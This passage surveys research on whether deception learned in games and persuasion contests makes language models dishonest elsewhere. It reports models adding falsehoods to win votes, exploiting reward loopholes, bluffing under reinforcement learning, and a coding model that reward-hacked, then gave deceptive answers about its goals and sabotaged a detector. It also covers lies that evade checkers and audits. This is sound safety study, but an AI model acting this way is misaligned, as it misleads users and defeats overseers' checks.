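*SPIRAL* offers some evidence from a game the model had not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a model on three simple games, then tested it on Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of two statements is true and tries to persuade the other to choose the false one. The trained model won 84.0 percent of its games, compared with 49.6 percent for the base model and 75.5 percent for a version of the base model that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

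Most of the game-trained model's 34-point gain over the base model may have little to do with deception. The instruction-tuned version, which had none of this game training, already scored about 26 points higher than the base model, probably in part because it could hold a conversation and answer in the required format. The game-trained model scored 8.5 points higher than the instruction-tuned version.

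The result also doesn't show that the model became a better liar, because a player can win Truth and Deception by misleading the guesser or by guessing correctly, and the overall win rate combines the two. Separate win rates for each role, ideally against the same opponent, would show which skill improved.

### Competing for an audience

In Werewolf self-play, listeners can learn to be suspicious, but the opponent in Conchello Vendrell and colleagues' conversation games was fixed, so it never became harder to fool.

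In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a similar setup in settings closer to business and politics. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. The characters did not see the original sources, so they had little chance of catching an invented detail.

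The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning is the same idea as STaR: the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Its loss is

L = L₀ − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

L₀ is the loss for rejection fine-tuning, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the messages, and tᵢ is the written opinion of audience member i. The weight of the second task, λ, was 1. A model trained this way learns why a message appealed to people as well as which message won.

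According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The social media figures come from a single trained model, but the sales and election pairs each combine results from two different models.

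The next table groups the results by model. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Contest | Model and method | Win rate | Messages flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
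| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The percentages in the last column make small changes look large. The test used 1,024 products, so the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches. The researchers ran the judging three times, and in two of the runs the share of flagged pitches was 2.54 percent both before and after training. Qwen's social media result is much larger, at about 32 more posts, and was consistent across all three runs.

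#### What counted as false

GPT-4o judged the messages by answering a set question about each one. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained numbers or statistics missing from the source. For instance, one post from a model trained with text feedback said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This test catches invented numbers, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contains no number.

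The question about sales was whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive business practices. This is an indirect test for false claims about a product. Comparing each claim with the product description would be clearer. One pitch, for example, included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention.

People checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 88. For each question, they checked ten positive and ten negative cases, but in the experiment GPT-4o flagged only a few sales pitches in a hundred. If it wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors would make up a large part of the 2.28 percent it flagged before training. Ten negative cases per question are too few to rule out that error rate.

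#### How much did deception help?

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This audience also preferred the trained models' messages. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average, but misleading sales pitches did. The increase was clearest for Llama trained with text feedback, where the share of pitches flagged as misleading rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent.

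The repetition also shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. An untrained model's messages shouldn't depend on who will later read them, yet untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66 percent in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second. Untrained Llama's rate was 7.78 percent in one and 5.86 percent in the other, so much of its apparent improvement after training could be chance. The strongest evidence that the training increased falsehood is that Qwen trained with text feedback reached 4.79 percent in both experiments, well above either of its untrained rates.

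The gain in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers to real people. In an online survey, 38 valid participants chose pitches from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

However, deception can explain only a small part of that gain. GPT-4o, the judge, flagged false claims in 2.6 percent of this model's pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won every vote instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the simulated win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. By the same calculation, deception explains at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. Unless the judge missed many false claims, the models won mainly by writing more appealing messages, and the extra falsehoods were largely a side effect.

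It is also uncertain whether competition caused the falsehoods. Any further training might make a model add more unsupported details, whichever messages it learned from. A useful control would be to train the same model on messages picked at random from each pair. If falsehoods increased just as much, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

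## Does deception learned in a game spread beyond it?

Models trained on Werewolf get better at hiding their role, which the game requires of werewolves. For people who use the model for other tasks, it matters more whether the training also makes it less honest with them.

Under the role-play hypothesis, learning to bluff in a game whose rules permit it doesn't make a model more deceptive elsewhere. A person can bluff at poker and still keep honest accounts, and a model might likewise treat lying as part of playing a werewolf. Under the disposition hypothesis, rewarding lies makes the model more willing to mislead people in general, because training changes the parameters it uses for everything else.

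The two hypotheses predict different results outside the game. Suppose a model trained on Werewolf has to write the press release from the MASK test, for a client who wants a lower poverty figure. If its lying in the game was role-play, it should misstate the figure no more often than before training. If its disposition changed, it should do so more often, and the increase should grow with more training on lying. Deception could also spread only partly, with the model lying only when a request resembles the game, such as a negotiation with an opponent and a score.

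People could also reuse methods developed for games to deceive others elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that a Werewolf agent's deception is confined to the game, but that its training method would work elsewhere. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote itself lessons on deceiving other players, and warns that the same process could in principle produce deceptive prompts for use outside games. These warnings concern misuse, not whether the training changes how a model treats ordinary users.

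### Narrow training with wider effects

Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on five "vulnerability games" in *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*. Each game has a loophole that lets the model earn more reward without doing the task properly. The loopholes involve tools, the model's evaluation of its own work, and proxy metrics (scores that stand in for the real goal). For example, a model that grades its own answers could learn to give itself full marks.

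The models consistently learned to exploit the loopholes and gave fewer correct or safe answers as a result. Zhou and colleagues report that these strategies transferred to new tasks, and that other models learned them when trained on data from a model that already had them. The abstract gives no rates for the exploits or the transfer. Unlike a werewolf's lies, which are legal moves, the exploits defeat the purpose of the task. A model could also become good at finding loopholes in scoring rules and still answer users' questions honestly.

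Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They built on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained two models on ordinary instruction-following data mixed with wrong medical advice, then tested them on questions from MASK.

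When 1 percent of the data was wrong advice, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score fell by 25 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 8 percent. These are relative changes, so a score of 60 would fall to 45 for Qwen and about 55 for Llama.

Ordinary training can also change the score a lot. Hu and colleagues report that a model trained on data with 2 percent wrong advice scored 10 percent below the original model but about 40 percent below a model trained only on the ordinary data. Both figures can be right only if the ordinary data raised the score by about half. A study of game training therefore needs a comparison model that received similar training without the deception.

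Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench to test whether the models' final answers contradicted their own reasoning. The table shows how often each model's answers were deceptive.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary data only | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% wrong advice | not reported | 22.8% |
| 5% wrong advice | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% wrong advice | 26.0% | 26.1% |
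| 20% wrong advice | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% wrong advice | 30.6% | not reported |
| 50% wrong advice | 26.7% | not reported |

Qwen's rate rises steadily with the share of wrong advice, but Llama's doesn't. The percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's increase from 18.9 to 22.8 percent is seven answers and could easily be chance. Training only on severely wrong medical advice had a clearer effect: Llama's rate was 34.5 percent, compared with 22.2 percent after training on correct advice.

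Giving wrong medical advice is unlike bluffing in a game, because the person asking wants the truth and may come to harm without it. In another of their experiments, which is closer to game training, an assistant talked with simulated users and then trained on its own conversations and the users' feedback. It became less honest when just 10 percent of the users were biased.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported wider effects from reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. They first trained a model on text in which 1 percent of the documents were about ways to cheat, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks from Anthropic's own training where this kind of cheating was possible.

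Once the model was cheating more than 2 percent of the time, it did worse on every test of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. It gave deceptive answers about its goals, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the researchers asked it to write a program for detecting reward hacking, the program was only 65 percent as effective as the baseline. Misalignment didn't increase in runs that penalised cheating, so the coding practice alone doesn't explain the change.

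Standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but up to 70 percent of its misalignment remained on tasks where it acted more independently. Testing a game-trained model only with chat questions could miss a similar problem.

### False answers that did not spread

In 2026, researchers got a more reassuring result when they trained models on their own false reasoning. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to infer each blogger's gender, argue for its answer and commit to it. The model was wrong 29 percent of the time. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on the wrong answers and another on the right ones. In a second version of the experiment, they trained both copies on arguments that had led to the right answer, but reversed the final answer for one copy.

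They tested the copies on unrelated subjects, including 90 questions about topics that China censors. Training on true answers had almost the same effect as training on false ones. All four copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. Without the copies trained on true answers for comparison, the drop could have looked like an effect of training on falsehoods.

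The models may not have known that the false answers were false, so the researchers ran a stronger test. They selected 34 wrong but persuasive answers. For 74 percent of them, a simple classifier could recover the right answer from the model's internal activity. Training on these cases made the model repeat the government's framing somewhat more often but had no effect on MASK. Telling the model that it was playing a deceiver who knew the truth had no consistent effect either.

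These results are evidence that false statements alone don't make a model generally dishonest, but they are weaker evidence about games. The researchers suspect that general deception requires a stable role, private information and repeated success at hiding it, all of which Werewolf has and the blog experiment lacked.

### What permission changes

The instructions a model receives during training can also affect whether a behaviour spreads. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

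They used the same technique against emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code usually gave some harmful answers on other subjects, but adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated these answers. The models still wrote insecure code, even without the instruction. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any bad behaviour didn't have this benefit.

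Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model would give a particular deceptive reply 1 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, but 50 percent of the time when told to deceive. The fine-tuning loss is the negative log of this probability, so it is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. With the instruction, the model can learn to produce the reply without becoming more deceptive in general.

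This could also explain an earlier finding about insecure code. Training models on it caused less misalignment when the user in the training examples said the code was for educational purposes. The code was equally insecure, but the request gave an innocent reason for writing it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar benefits in four other settings. In one, they trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the model always agreed. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too, but did so less if the training prompts included a statement that the user was correct. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Wording could also matter a great deal, as "Behave as if the above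 solution is correct" worked much better than the same instruction beginning with "Respond".

Both papers covered only supervised fine-tuning. The Anthropic and Redwood researchers tested the idea with reinforcement learning by adding one line that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment in other situations was 75 to 90 percent lower.

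These findings matter for games because the rules of a game like Werewolf permit deception. A model that knows it is playing a werewolf has an obvious reason to lie, so training on those lies may change its general behaviour very little. In El and Zou's sales and election contests, by contrast, votes sometimes rewarded falsehoods that the instructions prohibited. If deception spreads less when it is permitted, falsehoods learned in those contests should spread more than lies learned in Werewolf.

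#### Limits of the rules as protection

The rules may give weaker protection than an inoculation prompt, because they can allow deception without asking for it, as in the Among Us experiment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that even prompts written for inoculation often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten alternative prompts told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor. Giving a model the role of a werewolf might work well for the same reason, but this needs testing.

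Deception could also become tied to features of the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke in which training with the same prompt throughout made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on that prompt's features. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still trigger misaligned answers from a model inoculated during training on insecure code. A model trained on Werewolf might therefore be honest in ordinary conversation but deceptive in a salary negotiation, which, like Werewolf, has opposing sides and private information.

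*Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes using the inoculation prompt only with examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and adding clean examples with ordinary prompts. Developers who train a model on games could similarly mix in honest conversations that have no game rules, so that the model would also practise honesty in the setting in which people will use it.

Permission to lie can also increase lying within the game. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. Their actions conflicted with their statements 44 percent of the time without permission to lie and 65 percent with it, although some agents may have changed their plans. In a bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission made GPT-5 more deceptive but didn't help it win. Neither result comes from comparing models trained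 with and without permission, but developers may have to accept more lies in the game to get fewer outside it.

### When does a reward teach bluffing?

Deception can spread from a game only if the model learns it there. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) offers a way to predict when a reward will teach a model to bluff.

In one of their tasks, a model examines a short computer program and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. The answer "correct" always earns a reward *b*, because passing a few tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. A model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and be sure of earning *b*. An honest attempt to show the bug succeeds with probability *p*, and earns *r* only if it succeeds.

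The average reward for an honest attempt is *pr*, so honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

Suppose *b* is 0.5, *r* is 1 and the model finds a valid input 40 percent of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average and a bluff earns 0.5. If a GRPO group contains two bluffs and six honest attempts, its expected average reward is 0.425. The bluffs have an advantage of +0.075 and the honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.025, so training favours bluffing. If the model succeeded 60 percent of the time, training would favour honesty.

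The success rate *p* can also change during training. Below the threshold, training makes bluffs more common, but it also makes the remaining honest attempts more successful. Honesty recovers if *p* rises far enough before the honest attempts disappear, which is the race in the title.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The chance of a reward matched the model's original success rate, so both versions gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. They ran most of these tests on a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. In nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold, every lottery run ended in bluffing, while five of the checker runs stayed honest and two had no clear outcome.

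The full condition includes another influence:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on the problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the effect of training on problems where the unchecked answer is right. Rewarding the model for calling correct programs "correct" also makes it more likely to call buggy ones "correct". This effect weakens as the model settles on an answer for the correct programs, so a run can become less honest at first and then recover. In logic runs slightly above the basic threshold, honesty fell from 99 percent to 84–94 percent, then rose to 94–98 percent.

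Rewarding the honest answer too much causes a different problem. When *pr/b* was 3, two code models became too ready to report bugs. They labeled only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training.

Across seven combinations of task and model, no run that started above the basic threshold ended in bluffing. The researchers also checked whether the bluffing models had lost the ability to tell the answers apart. A classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still separate the two kinds of logic problem in the trained models, even though those models now gave the same answer to nearly every problem. This supports calling the behaviour bluffing rather than a mistake.

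These models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run. The main tests used new problems from the same task the model had trained on, so they measure how bluffing develops within a task but not whether it spreads to other tasks.

The comparison with Among Us is only approximate, because Bottman and Oblomkov's formula treats the reward for a bluff as fixed, whereas in the game it depends on the crewmates. With the win rates from the earlier example, 5 percent for confessing and 50 percent for lying, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so training strongly favours lying.

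### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a game of deception and then measured its honesty on a benchmark such as MASK. A good test would start with one instruction-tuned model and train four copies for the same length of time:

- The first copy plays ordinary Werewolf against itself, in every role, with a reward for winning.
- An open-role copy plays a version with the same amount of discussion, but everyone knows who the werewolves are.
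- A copy with explicit permission plays ordinary Werewolf with an added line saying that lying is acceptable in this game only.
- A copy without the game framing faces the same choices and rewards, but its prompt describes a real investigation at a company.

The researchers would first confirm that the ordinary copy had learned to lie more often or more convincingly in the game. They would then compare all four copies with the original model on MASK and report honesty separately from accuracy. MASK alone wouldn't be enough, given how Anthropic's model behaved in chat. The tests should also include longer tasks in which the model reports on its own work and could benefit from hiding a failure, negotiations that resemble the game, and a test of how well the model deceives when a user tells it to.

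| Result outside the game | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The ordinary copy lies no more than the open-role copy | The lying stayed in the game |
| The ordinary copy lies more than the open-role copy on every kind of test | The training changed a general disposition |
| All four copies lie more than the original model, by similar amounts | Something other than deception caused the change |
| The ordinary copy lies more only in negotiations | The lying depends on cues that resemble the game |
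| The copy with explicit permission lies less than the ordinary copy | Permission limits the spread |
| The copy without the game framing lies more than the ordinary copy | Knowing that it is a game limits the spread |
| The ordinary copy deceives better on request but no more often otherwise | The training improved a skill without changing the disposition |

The researchers would have to repeat each training run several times and use more than one family of models, since the wrong medical advice affected Qwen and Llama so differently. On a test with 500 questions and honesty near 50 percent, two equally honest models would often differ by three points by chance. A result of "no difference" would therefore not rule out a small loss of honesty, which could still matter in a product with millions of users.

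Running MASK on Bottman and Oblomkov's models could be a cheaper first test. When *pr/b* was 0.95 on the easier logic task, four runs with the checker ended between 68 and 85 percent honest, while four lottery runs ended in bluffing. All eight started from the same model and the same expected reward. If the bluffing models scored lower on MASK than the checker models, that would suggest that bluffing learned on a narrow task can spread. If they scored the same, the role-play hypothesis would gain some support, though a logic problem has no listener to deceive.

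## Can a game be designed so that honesty wins?

In the games so far, models lied when a lie could win a vote, a deal or a supply centre. Designers can change what a player gains from lying by changing the rules. The simplest way is to have the same players meet again, so that lying in one game can hurt a player in later ones.

### When players meet again

Suppose an adviser meets the same client every round and earns *b* per round as long as the client trusts her. A lie earns her an extra *g* once. The client catches the lie with probability *p* and then never trusts her again, so she earns nothing more. She values earnings in the next round at δ times the same earnings now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

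If she stays honest, her future earnings are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). A lie puts all of this at risk with probability *p*, so honesty pays when

pδb / (1 − δ) ≥ g

Comparing one lie with none is enough, because an adviser who gets away with a lie faces the same choice again in the next round.

With b = 1 and g = 3, δ must be at least 0.75 for honesty to be the better strategy if the client catches every lie. The minimum rises to 6/7 (about 0.86) if he catches half of them, and to about 0.98 if he catches one in twenty.

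The arrangement fails if the players know which round is last. The adviser has no future trust to protect in that round, so she lies. The client expects this and won't trust her in the last round however she behaves earlier, so she has no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The Diplomacy games in Good Start Labs' training run lasted ten phases, so a model that learned the length would have had little reason to keep a promise in the tenth.

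Anonymity causes a similar problem because a liar can move on to someone who hasn't heard about the lie. Cicero played in an anonymous league, where it could lose allies for breaking a promise in that game but not in the next. In training, the consequences of a lie must also affect the reward for the same episode, or the model won't learn from them.

The most serious weakness is that some lies go undetected. With δ at 0.9, the adviser's future payoffs are worth 9, so she won't risk them for a gain of 3 if the client catches every lie. But if she finds a kind of lie that he catches only 20 percent of the time, her expected loss falls to 1.8, less than the 3 she gains by lying. She would then tell the truth about whatever the client can check and lie about the rest. Repetition therefore produces honesty only where lies are likely to be caught, and it also rewards learning to lie in ways that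 are hard to catch.

### Paying someone to check

The chance of catching a lie can itself depend on a player's choices. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains Ω from giving a bad answer, for example because a confident guess pleases users. It receives r₁ if its answer passes or nobody checks it, and a lower amount r₂ if an audit exposes a bad answer. Good answers pay when

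a(r₁ − r₂) > Ω

Here *a* is the probability of an audit. The auditor earns *c* for each bad answer it catches, loses *f* for each false alarm and pays *k* for every audit. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its own behaviour alone,

probability of an audit = Ω / (r₁ − r₂)

share of good answers = (c − k) / (c + f)

Suppose Ω = 0.5, r₁ = 1, r₂ = −1, c = 1, k = 0.2 and f = 0.6. The auditor then checks 25 percent of answers, and half of all answers are good. Lowering r₂ to −3 makes the penalty harsher, but the auditor then checks only 12.5 percent of answers, and the share of good answers stays at half. Raising c, the auditor's reward for a catch, to 3 would increase the share of good answers to 78 percent.

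Training doesn't reliably settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues had a program switch between eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, one as a solver that wrote a program or declined to, and the other as an auditor that could write a test to try to make the program fail. The share of problems for which the solver wrote a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent, while the best comparison method ended at 59.8 percent.

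Some of this carried over to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems. The model gave wrong programs for 56.8 percent of them, compared with 84.0 percent for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But it also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The paper calls the wrong programs hallucinations, but a wrong program can be an honest mistake, so the experiment measures accuracy and caution. Declining a problem one can't solve is a form of honesty, but a model could also learn to decline anything that looks difficult.

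### Convincing a weaker checker

A prover-verifier game trains the speaker and the checker together. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems with known answers. They wanted solutions that a weaker model, and eventually a person, could check.

The prover is a large model prompted to play one of two roles. The helpful prover tries to get a high score from the verifier with a correct solution, and the sneaky prover tries to do so with a wrong one. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, a new verifier learns from earlier provers' solutions to score correct ones above wrong ones. A new prover then learns to get high scores from that verifier.

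The prover's reward depends on each solution's adjusted score, which is its score minus the batch average. A solution at or below the average earns −1. One above the average earns its adjusted score if its correctness suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with adjusted scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and only the first is correct. The rewards are +2, −1, −1 and −1. If the first had also been wrong, it would have earned −2, the lowest reward of the four.

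If a trick makes wrong solutions convincing, the sneaky prover will use it, so the next verifier can learn to distrust it. The helpful prover then has to convince the verifier in ways that are harder to fake, such as setting out each step clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the prover-verifier game with training for correct answers alone. The latter eventually made solutions largely unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. The benefit carried over to a new kind of checker, but on the same kind of problem.

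The prover also learned to write wrong solutions that people found harder to detect, according to a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. One model played both the helpful and sneaky provers, so training it to give checkable answers also taught it to mislead on request. Its prompt openly assigned the sneaky role, which might keep the behaviour from spreading, as permission did in the inoculation experiments. Testing the helpful prover on MASK could show whether it does.

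The argument depends on a verifier that wrong solutions can't fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack the verifiers, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round of training, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and training was unstable with one a tenth the size of the main verifier.

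#### Separating the answer from the explanation

The original method made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent after training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee therefore split the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it.

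With small models, the solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9 percent. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method got 22.3 percent, though they note that it could not reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translation counts as faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, as 99.8 percent did, even if it doesn't give the solver's real reasons. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to defend a wrong answer, although the training penalises it for doing so especially convincingly. Prover-verifier games therefore measure accuracy and checkability, neither of which establishes honesty. The goal of passing a test of truthfulness can even be a motive for deception. In the language-model experiments of *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the agents' goal was for an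 evaluator to judge them truthful.

#### Does more questioning help?

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends these games to several kinds of exchange between a verifier and one or more provers, and tests them on tasks that include checking code. In theory, repeated questioning makes a lie very unlikely to go undetected. If a false claim gets through each round with probability *q*, it gets through *T* rounds with probability qᵀ. If *q* is 0.5, the chance of it getting through five rounds is about 3 percent.

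That calculation assumes the rounds are independent. A verifier that doesn't know enough to notice an error may miss it every time, and then the chance after five rounds is still 50 percent. *Trust but Verify* (2026) therefore claims no formal guarantee for its language-model verifiers, and instead tests whether their verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether guarantees in earlier work apply to every strategy a prover might use or only to the average error. A low average error gives little protection against a deceptive prover, which would look for cases where the error is high.

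### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A judge who can't find an error alone may recognise it when one of the models points it out.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a common version of debate. Two debaters read a text, and each defends one of two answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments. A debater's win rate is how often it persuades the judge, averaged over both sides. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same debater argue. Judge accuracy is the more useful measure because training can raise the win rate by making a model more persuasive for false answers as well as true ones.

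The argument for debate assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Some results support this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports in its title that debate training helps the judge. But the outcome also depends on who the judge is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helps people but not weaker models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that if the debaters become much more capable than the judge, the reward can start to favour sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible.

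Earlier studies of debate also helped the judge. Kirchner and colleagues note that most of them used questions about a fictional story and let debaters support their claims with verified quotations from it. A debater couldn't invent a passage without getting caught, but many real arguments have no text to check against.

Debate doesn't require honest debaters, even when it leads the judge to the truth. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* assign each debater a statement to defend, forbid conceding, and make winning the main objective. One debater therefore has to argue against the better answer. Because the debaters don't choose their sides, the reward can't teach them to prefer the true side.

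*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a setup closer to ordinary training. In RLAIF, a language model acts as the judge and supplies the reward, so the model in training can learn to give wrong answers that the judge rewards. In this setup, one player, Alice, learned to write better solutions while also debating another player, Bob. With debate, accuracy on problems outside the training set stayed at its peak instead of declining as training continued. Accuracy took longer to reach that peak, partly because the researchers used smaller training updates to keep the two players' training stable.

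The researchers also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, because it is hard to judge progress from a steady win rate in self-play. Less reward hacking probably means fewer answers that mislead the judge, but accuracy does not directly measure honesty.

### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction is a way to reward truthful reports without knowing the right answers. It scores a report by how well it helps predict what other people report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is

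S = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source is the participant who receives the score, and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts.

Simply rewarding agreement wouldn't work. Suppose two reviewers judge answers, half of which are correct, and each reviewer independently forms the right opinion 80 percent of the time. They agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if both report their opinions, but every time if both always say "correct" without reading anything.

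Peer prediction can remove this incentive. When both reviewers are honest, one report of "correct" raises the probability of another from 50 to 68 percent. Using natural logarithms, the average score is 0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5), or about 0.07. When both always say "correct", the expert can predict the second report without seeing the first, so the score is 0. Peer prediction works here only if the expert knows how the reviewers behave. The last column shows what happens if the expert still assumes they are honest.

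| What the reviewers do | Agreement | Score if the expert adapts | Score if the expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their opinions | 68% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| One reports honestly, the other always says "correct" | 50% | 0 | −0.07 |
| Both always say "correct" | 100% | 0 | 0.31 |

Whether or not the expert adapts, it is an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "correct", because neither gains anything by switching to honest reports alone. This equilibrium gives a lower reward than honesty when the expert adapts, which is why the theory favours truthful reports, but more than four times the reward of honesty when the expert doesn't adapt.

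The reviewers could score even higher by relying on the same irrelevant clue. If half the answers are long and both reviewers call only the long ones correct, each report predicts the other perfectly and the score is log 2, or 0.69, even when the expert adapts. Models with similar training data may share many such clues and false beliefs.

#### A score that ignores empty answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a different score. For two reviewers and a batch of answers, a program counts how often both say "correct" (n₁₁), both say "incorrect" (n₀₀), or they disagree in either direction (n₁₀ and n₀₁). It then calculates the determinant

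D = n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁

The reward is D for one batch multiplied by D for a second, separate batch. If the reviewers agree that two answers in each batch are correct and two are incorrect, D is 4 for each batch and the reward is 16. If either reviewer always says "correct", D and the reward are both 0. But the reward is also 16 if both reviewers always report the opposite of what they think, so it doesn't favor honest reports over exactly reversed ones.

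The proof that honesty pays assumes that the reviewers' opinions are independent once the right answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the reviewers separately, but separate models can still have learned the same mistake. Their proof that the reviewers improve over time also assumes that the reviewers start close to a truthful reporting strategy.

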